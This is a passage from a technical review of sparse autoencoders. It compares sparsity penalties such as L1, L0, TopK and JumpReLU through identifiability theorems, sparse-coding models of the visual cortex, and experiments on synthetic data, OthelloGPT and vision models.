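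- Each input has exactly $k$ active features, and the learned dictionary is limited to the same $k$.
- The dictionary's average reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.
- No feature always occurs with another. Whenever one is active, any other is inactive at least some fixed share of the time.
- The strengths vary over their whole range, without piling up at particular values.

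The learned dictionary then contains a close match for every feature whose probability of being active exceeds a constant times the combined probability of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. If the probabilities fall with the square of a feature's rank, the guaranteed number of matches grows with the square root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than the guaranteed number.

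The first premise causes the most difficulty because nobody knows the true $k$ for a language model, and it probably differs between tokens. Peng and colleagues found some tolerance for a wrong $k$ in simulations, but they have no theorem for that case and acknowledge that choosing $k$ is an open practical problem. The tolerance can be small when features are correlated. In a toy experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2 was enough to blend such features.

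A third theorem relaxes the rule against features that always occur together. Suppose a "dog" feature is never active without a broader "pet" feature. Call their directions $a_c$ and $a_p$, for child and parent, and their strengths $z_c$ and $z_p$. For any number $t$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + t z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - t a_p).$$

The right-hand side is an equally exact explanation with a different direction for "dog". As long as the strength of "pet" stays above zero, both latents are active on the same inputs as before. Peng and colleagues therefore guarantee only that an SAE recovers which inputs such features are active on, not the features' directions.

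This means the penalty can determine the direction. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, "pet" has strength 2 and "dog" has strength 1, and the new "dog" direction is rescaled to length one.

| $t$ | Strength of "pet" | Strength of "dog" | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true directions) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 2 | 4.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.41 |

L0 is the same for all three, so it can't distinguish them. L1 is lowest for the last, in which the "dog" direction includes some of "pet". That option only works if "pet" is always at least as strong as "dog", since otherwise the strength of "pet" would have to be negative on some inputs. If "dog" can be many times stronger than "pet", L1 is lowest for the true directions, while L0 still can't distinguish the options. Neither penalty is right in general, and which one does better depends on how the strengths are distributed.

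### Whether two SAEs must agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the true features. Two SAEs trained separately on the same data should end up with nearly the same dictionary and codes. If they don't, at least one of them has failed to recover the true features, though both could be wrong even if they agree.

The paper gives an example in which encoders share a dictionary but produce different codes. The dictionary contains two perpendicular directions, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and two more in the same plane, one tilted towards each. With a suitable tilt, we can write the point $(2,2)$ either as $2e_1 + 2e_2$ or as 1.49 times each of the tilted directions. Both codes have two active latents, so L0 and TopK do not distinguish between them, while L1 is 4 for the first and 2.98 for the second. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist but does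 not show that they are common. The proof uses an extreme case in which every direction lies in a space of only $k$ dimensions.

To rule out such cases, the paper proposes a weaker form of restricted isometry. The isometry must hold only for groups formed by combining the active latents of two inputs that actually occur, rather than for all groups of $2k$ directions. If two SAEs meet this condition and several others, their dictionaries and codes must be almost the same, and the remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The penalty that produced the codes does not appear in the theorem.

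| Premise | How it fares in practice |
|---|---|
| Approximate isometry holds for every pair of inputs | Researchers can estimate the average deviation, but the theorem needs the worst case |
| For each latent, some two inputs have only that latent in common | Fails for a "dog" latent that always occurs with "pet" |
| For each set of $k$ latents that occurs, the strengths fill a $k$-dimensional region | Plausible, but hard to test |
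| Strengths are the best possible for the chosen latents | Fails for L1 because of shrinkage, but refitting the strengths repairs it |
| Reconstruction error is below a fixed limit on every input | Fails by a huge margin |

The last premise is by far the most demanding. With 40 active latents and activations scaled to length one, the constants in the proof require an error below $10^{-3900}$. The measured squared error on the small language model Pythia-160M was between 0.15 and 0.18. The constants are surely much stricter than necessary, but we can't use the theorem to determine whether two SAEs with realistic errors should agree.

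After a conference had accepted the paper, its authors checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that their original premise about strengths was too weak. It required strengths to vary among inputs with the same active latents in the first SAE, but the proof needs them to vary among inputs with the same active latents in both SAEs.

### What a one-layer encoder misses

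The theorems so far assume that the method finds the best sparse code for each activation, which an SAE's one-pass encoder may not do. Mencattini and colleagues call the difference between the encoder's codes and the best ones an amortization gap.

A small example shows where the gap comes from. Three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and strengths cannot be negative. Every point in the plane then has exactly one code with at most two active latents. The encoder needs one set of weights to compute the first latent's strength correctly when the second is also active, and a different set when the third is active instead. But an ordinary encoder has only one set of weights per latent. If those weights are correct when the second latent is active, then at a point where the first latent should have strength 1 and the third 0.5, the encoder gives the first a strength of 0.5.

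O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that this is a general problem. If features outnumber dimensions and all combinations of up to $k \geq 2$ features can occur, no encoder with a single linear layer followed by a simple nonlinearity can find the right code for every input. This is true even when the directions satisfy restricted isometry, which would let a search find every code. The theorem concerns all possible sparse codes, so an encoder could still do well on a narrower set of inputs. They also found that more powerful encoders produced more accurate codes on synthetic data and more interpretable latents on GPT-2.

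*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tested how much each obstacle matters by changing a TopK SAE in three steps. The first change lets latents be negative as well as positive. The second adds a penalty for violating the approximate isometry, and the paper calls the result an "identifiable SAE". The third replaces the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. For each version, the researchers trained several SAEs with different random seeds, matched their latents, and measured the overlap between the latents active on the same input. An overlap of 1 means the same latents were active in both SAEs. The search column shows the overlap when a search algorithm, instead of the encoder, chose the codes.

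| Version | Synthetic | Synthetic, with search | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On synthetic data, the final version agrees with itself almost perfectly and has almost no reconstruction error. The data had 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active. The coherence guarantee could cover at most 15 active directions, so this is direct evidence that recovery can succeed well beyond the worst-case bound. The search column shows that the dictionary was already good after the first change and that the simple encoder was limiting the quality of the codes. TopK's very low score is weak evidence about real SAEs, because the synthetic data included negative strengths, which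 ordinary TopK latents can't represent.

The gains are uneven on real activations. Allowing negative values helped a lot on Pythia-160M and hardly at all on the vision model DINOv2. Adding the isometry penalty then lowered the overlap on Pythia-160M and raised it on DINOv2. The five-step encoder had the best reconstruction on both models and the worst overlap. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. It is also possible that real activations are not sparse sums of 4,096 directions, in which case there may be no single answer for the SAEs to converge on.

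The results for ordinary TopK also show that dictionaries can be more stable than codes. On Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the overlap in active latents was 0.40. Two people could label nearly the same direction and still disagree about which inputs contain the concept.

### When different penalties must agree

Suppose a model's activations are sums of at most $k$ features, the feature directions satisfy restricted isometry, and the data contain enough different combinations and strengths of features. If two SAEs both reconstruct the activations almost exactly with at most $k$ active latents, each must be close to the true dictionary and codes, so they must be close to each other, even if one used TopK and the other JumpReLU. This guarantee covers an SAE trained with L1 only if its code is equally sparse after we correct for shrinkage, which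 an inactive direction like $d$ can prevent.

Conversely, if two penalties lead to clearly different dictionaries, at least one of the premises is false. The features may not be sparse or linear, some may always occur together, one of the SAEs may have the wrong $k$, or training may have stopped short of a good solution. We can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Only some of these causes would mean that the model has no definite features to find.

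SAEs for language models have reconstruction errors far above what the theorems allow, an unknown $k$, and families of related features. This doesn't prove that the penalty changes which concepts they find, but no theorem rules it out. When a family such as "pet" and "dog" can be described equally exactly in several ways, the L1 penalty can determine which directions the SAE learns, but the same latents would be active on the same inputs either way.

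## The same question in models of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists were comparing sparsity penalties long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They wanted to explain why neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond to the patterns they do. Their models describe photographs as sums of a few learned patterns, much as an SAE describes activations. They could also compare the learned patterns with separately measured responses of neurons in cats, monkeys and other animals.

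### Sparse codes for natural images

A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark that makes it respond. Many V1 neurons, known as simple cells, respond to an edge or stripe of a certain width, at a certain angle, in one small part of the image. Their receptive fields are therefore localized and oriented.

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) tested whether sparsity could explain these properties. Olshausen and Field cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery and learned a dictionary of 192 directions. Each direction is a list of pixel values, so we can view it as a small picture and compare it with a receptive field. The loss was squared error plus a sparsity penalty, as in an SAE, but they searched for the best code for each patch instead of training an encoder.

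Nearly all the directions were localized and oriented. On average, they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. Principal component analysis, which has no sparsity penalty, produced patterns that spread over the whole patch. Most of these patterns resembled no known receptive field.

Olshausen and Field report "qualitatively similar results" with three penalties: L1, the log measure, and $-e^{-x^2}$, which levels off for large values. They also made artificial images out of known parts, such as single pixels or small striped patches, and recovered the parts with each penalty.

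### Limiting the number of active units

Later recordings included many receptive fields that these models had not produced, such as small round spots with no preferred angle. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, suggest that earlier experimenters missed the round fields because they searched for cells using bars and stripes, which would mean that the fields found in recordings also depended on the method.

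In 2007, Rehn and Sommer argued that earlier models had used the wrong kind of sparsity. Those models penalized the average activity of their units (the equivalent of latents), which is called soft sparseness. Rehn and Sommer instead limited the number of active units, as an L0 penalty does. According to *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011), Rehn and Sommer's model learned small spots, striped patches and long edges in quantitative agreement with recorded neurons, which no other sparse coding model had achieved.

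Zylberberg and colleagues then found the same variety in a network of 1,536 simulated neurons that communicate through spikes. Each neuron fired an average of 0.05 times per image, and a neuron can't fire a fraction of a spike, so only a few could be active at once. This supports Rehn and Sommer's explanation, but the variety could also come from the number of units. The two newer models had three and six times as many units as pixels, while Olshausen and Field's had fewer units than pixels.

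Bornschein and colleagues focused on the round receptive fields. They trained three models on the same image patches:

- The standard model uses L1, and its units can have any strength.
- The binary model also adds patterns together, but each unit is either fully on or off.
- The occlusion model has binary units too, but where two patterns overlap, each pixel takes the stronger value instead of the sum. This roughly imitates one object hiding another.

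The share of round fields was lowest with L1, higher with binary units, and by far the highest in the occlusion model. In recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice, the share was well above that in the two additive models (L1 and binary units) but tended to be lower than in the occlusion model.

The proposed explanation resembles the "Canada" example, where the choice was between two latents and one. A vertical stripe laid over a horizontal one produces something like a round spot where they cross. If each stripe has brightness 1, the crossing has brightness 2. The L1 model can use both stripes at half strength to describe a spot of brightness 1, so it doesn't need a separate unit for spots. Binary units can't be turned down, so a model that uses them benefits from a separate spot unit. In the occlusion model, overlapping stripes don't produce a spot.

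Under any of the four common rules, SAEs add up directions and let their strengths vary, so this particular reason for learning a separate latent doesn't apply. But a limit on active latents can have a similar effect, because one latent uses less of the limit than two.

The largest difference in this study came from how the patterns combine, not from the sparsity penalty. The occlusion model still had far more round fields when Bornschein and colleagues fixed both binary models at the same sparsity. The models with more round fields also reconstructed images less accurately. On four example patches, the relative error was 0.08 to 0.12 for L1, 0.37 to 0.47 for the binary model and 0.42 to 0.63 for the occlusion model.

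Shelton, Sheikh and colleagues (2015) combined the occlusion rule with a spike-and-slab prior in *Nonlinear Spike-And-Slab Sparse Coding for Interpretable Image Encoding*. On images full of overlapping objects, their model learned edge-like parts close to those used to generate the images, while a standard L1 model did not at any level of sparsity. But the images suited the occlusion rule, and the two models differed in both the prior and the combination rule, so the prior may explain little of the difference in results.

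### L1 with a larger dictionary

L1 can produce the missing shapes too if the dictionary is large enough. In *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009), Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland kept the L1 penalty and varied the dictionary size and the share of active units. Their preprocessed image patches had about 100 independent dimensions. With 100 directions, they got the familiar striped patches. They then trained dictionaries 2.5, 5 and 10 times as large, testing each size with 10%, 5% and 1% of units active.

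As either the dictionary size or the sparsity increased, the directions split into families of spots, long ridges and gratings (repeated stripes). The split was clearest in a dictionary of 1,024 directions with about ten active per patch. This variety did not require an L0 penalty, though Zylberberg and colleagues caution that nobody had quantitatively compared the shapes from such L1 models with recorded neurons.

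Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, added that these more varied dictionaries allow a lower L1 norm at the same accuracy. The L1 penalty itself therefore favors variety once there are enough units.

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, explain why so many penalties lead to localized, oriented patterns. Take a single unit with a direction $w$ of length one. Its best strength for an image patch $x$ depends only on how far the patch extends along $w$, so we can write it as $g(w^{\top}x)$. With L1, $g$ is soft thresholding, and with L0 it is hard thresholding. Apart from keeping the length of $w$ fixed, learning then changes the direction by

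$$\Delta w \propto x\, g(w^{\top}x).$$

This gradually increases the average of $F(w^{\top}x)$, where $F$ is the integral of $g$. The penalty therefore influences the direction only through $F$.

Most patches of a natural image contain nothing like a given edge, but a few match it strongly. The values of $w^{\top}x$ therefore have long tails if $w$ is a localized edge, and are closer to a bell curve if $w$ is a random pattern. A Laplace distribution, which has long tails, can represent the first case, and a bell curve of the same variance the second. With a variance of 1 and a threshold of 3, the average of $F$ is about 35 times as high for the Laplace distribution under soft thresholding, and about 15 times as high under hard thresholding. The localized edge therefore scores higher than the random pattern under both penalties.

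Brito and Gerstner compared a few candidate patterns under five learning rules, including ones based on L1 and L0, and the localized edge scored highest under all five. But reversing the sign of a working rule produces random patterns, and linear or symmetric rules do not produce oriented patterns.

They also simulated networks of 50 and 1,000 competing units. The receptive fields were somewhat shorter with L0, but network size and image preprocessing could matter more than the rule. They concluded that oriented receptive fields can't show which model is right, and that even the variety of shapes is weak evidence. They noted that the learned units' activity generally does not follow the assumed prior, so a match with the prior can't explain the patterns.

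### Comparing penalties at equal sparsity

*Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023) separated the form of the penalty from the amount of sparsity. It compared L1 with three methods closer to L0. CEL0 was the most successful. It is a continuous penalty with the same best solutions as L0 but fewer poor solutions where a search can get stuck.

Rentzeperis and colleagues began with 500 units and adjusted each method to reach the same reconstruction error. L1 needed the most active units and CEL0 the fewest. The CEL0 dictionary had more varied shapes, including spots and long patterns that were mostly absent with L1. Because the CEL0 codes were also sparser, this apparent support for Rehn and Sommer could reflect the level of sparsity rather than the choice of penalty. Rentzeperis's team therefore trained a stricter L1 model with as few active units as CEL0,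 and a looser CEL0 model with as many as L1.

| Model | Active units | Variety of shapes | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEL0 | few | high | same as L1 |
| L1 | more | low | same as CEL0 |
| Stricter L1 | as few as CEL0 | high | about 3 times that of L1 |
| Looser CEL0 | as many as L1 | mostly low | about one fifth that of L1 |

Most of the variety therefore came from having few active units, not from the penalty's formula. The looser CEL0 model kept a few unusual shapes, so the formula may also have had a small effect.

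Rentzeperis and colleagues then compared the shapes with 119 receptive field components recorded in V1 of macaques and 171 from the next visual area, V2. Most of the recorded components were round or slightly elongated, and the two less sparse models, one with L1 and one with CEL0, matched them best. Rehn and Sommer had found that soft sparseness fitted the neurons poorly. Rentzeperis and colleagues suspect that the findings differ because of the optimization methods or the wider range of sparsity levels they could test. Bornschein and colleagues point out that in earlier additive models with many round fields, researchers had set the sparsity by hand, in one case choosing the level that best matched the recordings.

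The penalties differed much more in efficiency. With about the same number of active units, L1 needed a dictionary of roughly 5,000 units to reconstruct images as well as CEL0 did with 500. Shrinkage probably explains part of this difference. Hard thresholding, another of the methods, is also designed to minimize L0 but performed worse than CEL0, so how researchers optimize a penalty also matters.

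The dictionaries explain little of the difference in error and sparsity between the methods. When Rentzeperis and colleagues had each method compute codes with the other methods' dictionaries, its error and sparsity stayed about the same. The dictionaries looked different but worked equally well, so the researchers couldn't use reconstruction error to tell which one was closer to the brain's.

Rentzeperis and colleagues argue that the cortex probably uses something close to L0, because a few strongly active neurons use less energy than many weakly active ones. But the recorded shapes fit both penalties, so the case for L0 rests on this efficiency argument. Neither penalty reproduced everything in the recordings. Some V1 neurons are sharply tuned to a particular angle and others are barely tuned, with a fairly even spread between them, but most units in every model with 500 units were sharply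 tuned.

### What the recordings could settle

Localized, oriented patterns appeared under nearly every penalty tried on natural images, so they are probably not artifacts of a particular penalty. The evidence is much weaker for the mix of shapes, which changed with the penalty in some experiments but also with the size of the dictionary, the number of active units and the preprocessing. Someone comparing a small L1 dictionary with a large L0 one could easily attribute variety to the penalty when it came from the extra units. The same mistake is possible when comparing two SAEs that differ in both sparsity rule and L0.

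Researchers could use recorded neurons to argue about which mix was right, although two teams still disagreed about whether soft sparseness fits. They have no such recordings for language models. They can read every activation, but the SAE learns from those activations, so the activations correspond to the photographs, not to the neurons.

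## Experiments that compare one form of sparsity with another

When researchers compare two kinds of SAE, they rarely change only the penalty. Each common sparsity rule also determines when a latent is active, and most come with their own additions to the training method. In the table, a latent's score is the number the encoder computes for it before applying the rule.

| Rule | Sparsity term in the loss | When a latent is active | Usual additions |
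|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | L1 | Its score is above zero | None |
| JumpReLU | L0 | Its score is above a learned threshold | An approximate gradient for the threshold |
| TopK | None | Its score is among the $k$ largest | An extra loss that revives dead latents |

An experiment that compares two rows of the table tests all the differences between them at once, so the penalty may explain little of any difference in the results.

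### The region where a latent is active

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, studied the third column of this table. They describe a sparsity rule as a projection, which replaces the list of scores $v$ with the nearest list in some permitted set $S$:

$$\Pi_S(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|_2^2.$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, the lists must also have at most $k$ non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU shifted by the threshold with a step that adds the threshold back. The step is a projection onto lists of zeros and ones. For example, ReLU turns the scores (3, 1, −2) into (3, 1, 0), while TopK with $k = 1$ and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 both give (3, 0, 0).

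The rule determines the shape of the region of activation space where a latent is active. With ReLU, latent $i$ is active where $w_i^{\top}x + b_i$ is positive, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU threshold shifts this boundary but keeps it flat. With TopK, a latent is active only where its score is among the $k$ highest. If the encoder has no offsets, latents $i$ and $j$ have equal scores where $(w_i - w_j)^{\top}x = 0$, and doubling an activation doubles every score without changing their order. Whether a latent is active then depends only on the activation's direction, and its region is a set of pyramids with their tips at the origin.

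A latent can match a concept exactly only if the concept fits a region of the right shape. For ReLU and JumpReLU, a flat boundary has to separate the concept from all the others. For TopK, the concept needs its own range of directions. It also needs about as many latents as every other concept, because $k$ is the same for every input. ReLU and JumpReLU latents have regions of the same shape, so this argument gives no reason to expect a difference between L1 and L0 as such.

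Hindupur and colleagues first trained SAEs with 128 latents on six clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters lay in directions 60 degrees apart, with their centers alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. The three near clusters sat inside the triangle formed by the three far ones, so no straight line could separate a near cluster from all the others. They scored the best latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on the whole cluster and nowhere else. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs both scored 1 on a far cluster and at most 0.5 on a near one.

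The shape of the regions explains only part of this. A straight line can put a near cluster and just one far cluster on the same side, which would give an F1 of about 0.67, so the trained SAEs did worse than they had to. TopK should have done well on both kinds of cluster, because all six clusters lie in different directions. Its single best latent captured the far cluster, but on average its top five latents were mediocre on both kinds. The smallest $k$ tested was 4, which is large for two-dimensional data, and at high $k$ TopK could use two latents as ordinary axes for all the data.

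The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions but about the same total variance. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and explained over 80% of the variance in nearly every cluster. The test did not include BatchTopK, which might avoid part of TopK's problem because it lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

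### An encoder designed for the data

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE for concepts of this kind, called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder). Each latent has its own point $w_i$ in activation space, and its score depends on how close the activation is to that point:

$$z = \text{Sparsemax}(v), \qquad v_i = -\eta\,\|x - w_i\|_2^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a learned scale. Sparsemax is the projection onto lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. It turns the scores −0.1, −0.4 and −2, for example, into 0.65, 0.35 and 0. A latent is therefore active only near its own point, and the number of active latents can vary. The penalty is a version of L1 that multiplies each latent's strength by its squared distance from the activation.

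SpaDE had latents with an F1 score of 1 for both near and far clusters. In the second test, one setting used almost exactly as many latents per cluster as the cluster had dimensions.

Two further tests used neural network activations. The first took them from a two-layer language model trained on sentences from a simplified English grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly. ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched them less well, and the best level of sparsity differed for each part of speech. TopK also needed a different $k$ for each. The setup favored the other three methods, because Hindupur and colleagues reported each one's best results from a range of settings but reused SpaDE's settings from the synthetic clusters.

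The second network was the vision model DINOv2, tested on photographs from ten classes. SpaDE's best latents matched the classes more closely than those of the other three methods, with a perfect F1 score for four classes, including gas pumps and tench, a fish. All four methods still had some latents that tended to be active together across different classes.

SpaDE suits concepts that are far apart in activation space, and the synthetic clusters were designed to be far apart. All four tests also used concepts that exclude one another. A word was either a noun or a verb, and a photograph showed either a fish or a gas pump. The features in "Canada", however, are all present at once. SpaDE can in principle represent sums of features if researchers rescale the data and add a direction of all zeros, but these experiments didn't test whether it would find the separate features. It can also split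 a concept into special cases, as it did with one of the six clusters in the plane.

SpaDE differs from the other methods in its encoder, its penalty and its decoder, whose directions can have any length, so its success shows that the design of the whole method matters. The comparison between ReLU with an L1 penalty and JumpReLU with an L0 penalty comes closest to isolating the effect of the penalty, and both failed on the same cluster.

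### Concepts that form curves

Regions of different shapes also appear in SAEs for a large language model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values change gradually, such as days, years, colors and temperatures. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that differed only in one such value and found that the activations lay along smooth curves or surfaces. When they moved an activation from the position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

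Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on these activations: ReLU with L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. They analyzed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. To reconstruct a curve well, the SAEs needed far more latents than the curve occupied dimensions. The paper reports this as an average over the five types, so we can't tell from it which type came closest to a compact description.

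The types still had a lot in common. Most learned some latents that followed the last digit of a year, and were active once every ten years, and others that followed the decade. In each type, latents specialized in particular days of the week, but the borders between them differed from type to type. TopK divided the space by angle and L1 divided it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues had predicted.

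An activation halfway between two days could therefore activate the Wednesday latent in one SAE and the Thursday latent in another, even though both describe the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this might also explain why SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different latents. If so, two SAEs can have different latents and still describe the same structure in the model.

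Latents that cover the same curve can point in quite different directions, which is a problem for comparisons that match latents by the similarity of their directions. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to group latents by concept, cosine similarity between directions didn't recover the groups for colors, days and temperature. A method based on which latents were active together, or tended not to be, worked much better. They applied it to a BatchTopK SAE and found groups for temperature, colors and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

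They also ran a synthetic test with 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. Because they used only TopK, the test can show how the results depend on $k$ but not how TopK compares with other sparsity rules.

### Searching for planted features

Synthetic data can also test whether an SAE finds features that combine in the way most researchers assume. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They compared each true feature with the most similar direction in the SAE's dictionary.

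When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a second version, some features were active on about one input in 16 and others on about one in 300,000, a spread closer to what researchers see in language models. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. Most of the features that each type missed were rare. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction score did not reflect how many more features TopK recovered.

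This is the strongest evidence so far that the choice of sparsity rule can decide which features an SAE finds. TopK also succeeded where no guarantee applied. The coherence bound covers only 5 active features even for the best possible dictionary of this size, and only one if the directions are random.

The reason TopK did so well is less clear, but it probably lies in how TopK trains rather than in a better match with the data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. TopK assumes a fixed number of active features, but in this data the number usually ranged from about 11 to 29, because each feature was active at random, independently of the others. BatchTopK failed even though it allows for this variation.

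Unlike these features, real ones also tend to occur together, and Korznikov and colleagues expect such data to be harder. We can't assume TopK would keep its lead, because a fixed $k$ was a serious handicap on Hindupur's clusters, where concepts differed greatly in how many latents they needed.

### L1 against TopK on a smaller model

Korznikov's synthetic test had no L1 SAE. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared L1 with TopK using a tiny network that had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions. The network kept 22 of them and dropped the 10 least important. Bal trained three SAEs for each setting on the network's activations, each with 128 latents, and counted a feature as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction.

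| Method | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

TopK had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level, but it recovered clearly more features only in the sparsest SAEs. With more active latents, both methods recovered few features, and the SAE with the best reconstruction recovered the fewest. On average, only about one of the 22 features was active at a time, so even an L0 of 4 was higher than the data required.

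The comparison at an L0 of about 4 isn't perfectly matched, because the L1 SAE had a slightly higher L0. TopK's recovery fell from 100% to 53% between $k = 4$ and $k = 6$. If that decline was steady, the difference in L0 would account for about 10 of the 23 percentage points between the two SAEs' recovery. The TopK SAEs also had an extra loss to revive dead latents.

To measure shrinkage, Bal refitted the strengths for the sparsest SAE of each type, as Gao and colleagues had done. The L1 SAE's error fell by 91% and its strengths rose by 22.5% on average. The TopK SAE's error fell by 65%, but its average strength didn't change. Shrinkage therefore explains most of the L1 SAE's error on this data. It doesn't explain the missing features, because refitting the strengths doesn't change the directions.

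Even when an SAE recovers a feature's direction, the latent with that direction may never be active when the feature is present. Bal tested this by switching off latents and measuring the change in the network's output, but only for two TopK SAEs, with $k$ at 4 and 13. In the SAE with $k = 4$, 2 of the 22 matching latents were never active on inputs that contained only their feature.

Both cases had the same cause. The network had stored two features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had only one latent for that line. Since latents can't be negative, it was active for one feature and inactive for the other. Bal's measure ignored the sign, so it counted both features as recovered. When Bal pushed the activation backwards along the latent's direction, the output for the missing feature rose strongly, so a researcher could use the latent to steer that feature but not to detect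 it. Latents are also non-negative in ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, so this failure isn't specific to TopK, although Bal did not run the test on an L1 SAE.

Bal later rewrote the training code to make runs exactly repeatable, and retrained both TopK SAEs with the same settings. The one with $k = 13$ now recovered 18 of the 22 features, up from an average of two or three in the original runs. This increase is larger than any difference between L1 and TopK in the table. Bal did not retrain the L1 SAEs, so we don't know whether TopK's advantage would remain if they were retrained too.

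### Board positions as known concepts

Games are a compromise between synthetic data and ordinary language. OthelloGPT is a language model trained on the moves of Othello games, and simple classifiers can recover the state of the board from its activations. Researchers can therefore check whether an SAE has a latent for, say, an enemy piece on a particular square. One researcher compared several sparsity rules by counting how many of 180 facts about the board had a single latent that reliably identified them.

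| Rule | Board facts identified |
|---|---|
| No sparsity rule | 1 |
| Penalty on the squared ratio of L1 to L2 | 21 |
| L1 on all but the $k$ largest latents | 28 |
| L1 | 29 |
| TopK | 34 |
| Smooth approximation of L0 | 38 |
| A limit that adapts to each input | 43 |
| TopK that keeps a trace of the other latents | 45 |

Using a sparsity rule made far more difference than the choice of rule. Even the worst rule found 21 facts, compared with one fact without a rule.

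The ranking among the rules is much less reliable. For each new method, the table shows the best SAE from a partly manual search, while the L1 SAE used a setting from an earlier project. That project found 33 facts with the same L1 setting, so a difference of a few facts could be chance. The SAEs also differed widely in how many latents were active. About a third of the latents in the best smooth-L0 SAE had strengths above 1, while the adaptive limit left only about 4% above 0.01. The researcher did not consider the results strong evidence against L1. The results also don't show whether a rule helped because of its form or because it led to a better level of sparsity.

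### Changing one thing at a time

Jacquier and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a penalty. They compared TopK SAEs for vision models with and without an added penalty. They kept everything else the same, including $k$, the size of the dictionary and the length of its directions, and repeated each comparison with three random seeds.

The average monosemanticity scores improved in nearly all cases, but those scores depend on a vision model's measure of how similar two images are. As a second check, Jacquier and colleagues used the photographs' labels to find the most common class among the images that activated each latent, then calculated that class's share of those images. The L1 penalty on unselected latents raised the average share from 0.24 to 0.38 for one model and from 0.22 to 0.28 for another, both with $k = 32$. The ratio of L1 to L2 had a smaller effect. Most of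 the gains in monosemanticity remained when they tested the SAEs on a different set of photographs.

So a penalty can make latents more selective without changing the number that TopK keeps. But Jacquier and colleagues scored latents one at a time and didn't compare the sets of concepts the SAEs found. They also always used TopK, so we can't tell from their results what would happen if a penalty replaced it.

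Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, instead changed the function that turns scores into strengths, replacing ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK with a ratio of two polynomials whose coefficients the SAE learns. Since this function can copy ReLU exactly, they could prove that the best such SAE reconstructs at least as well as the best ReLU SAE with the same average L0.

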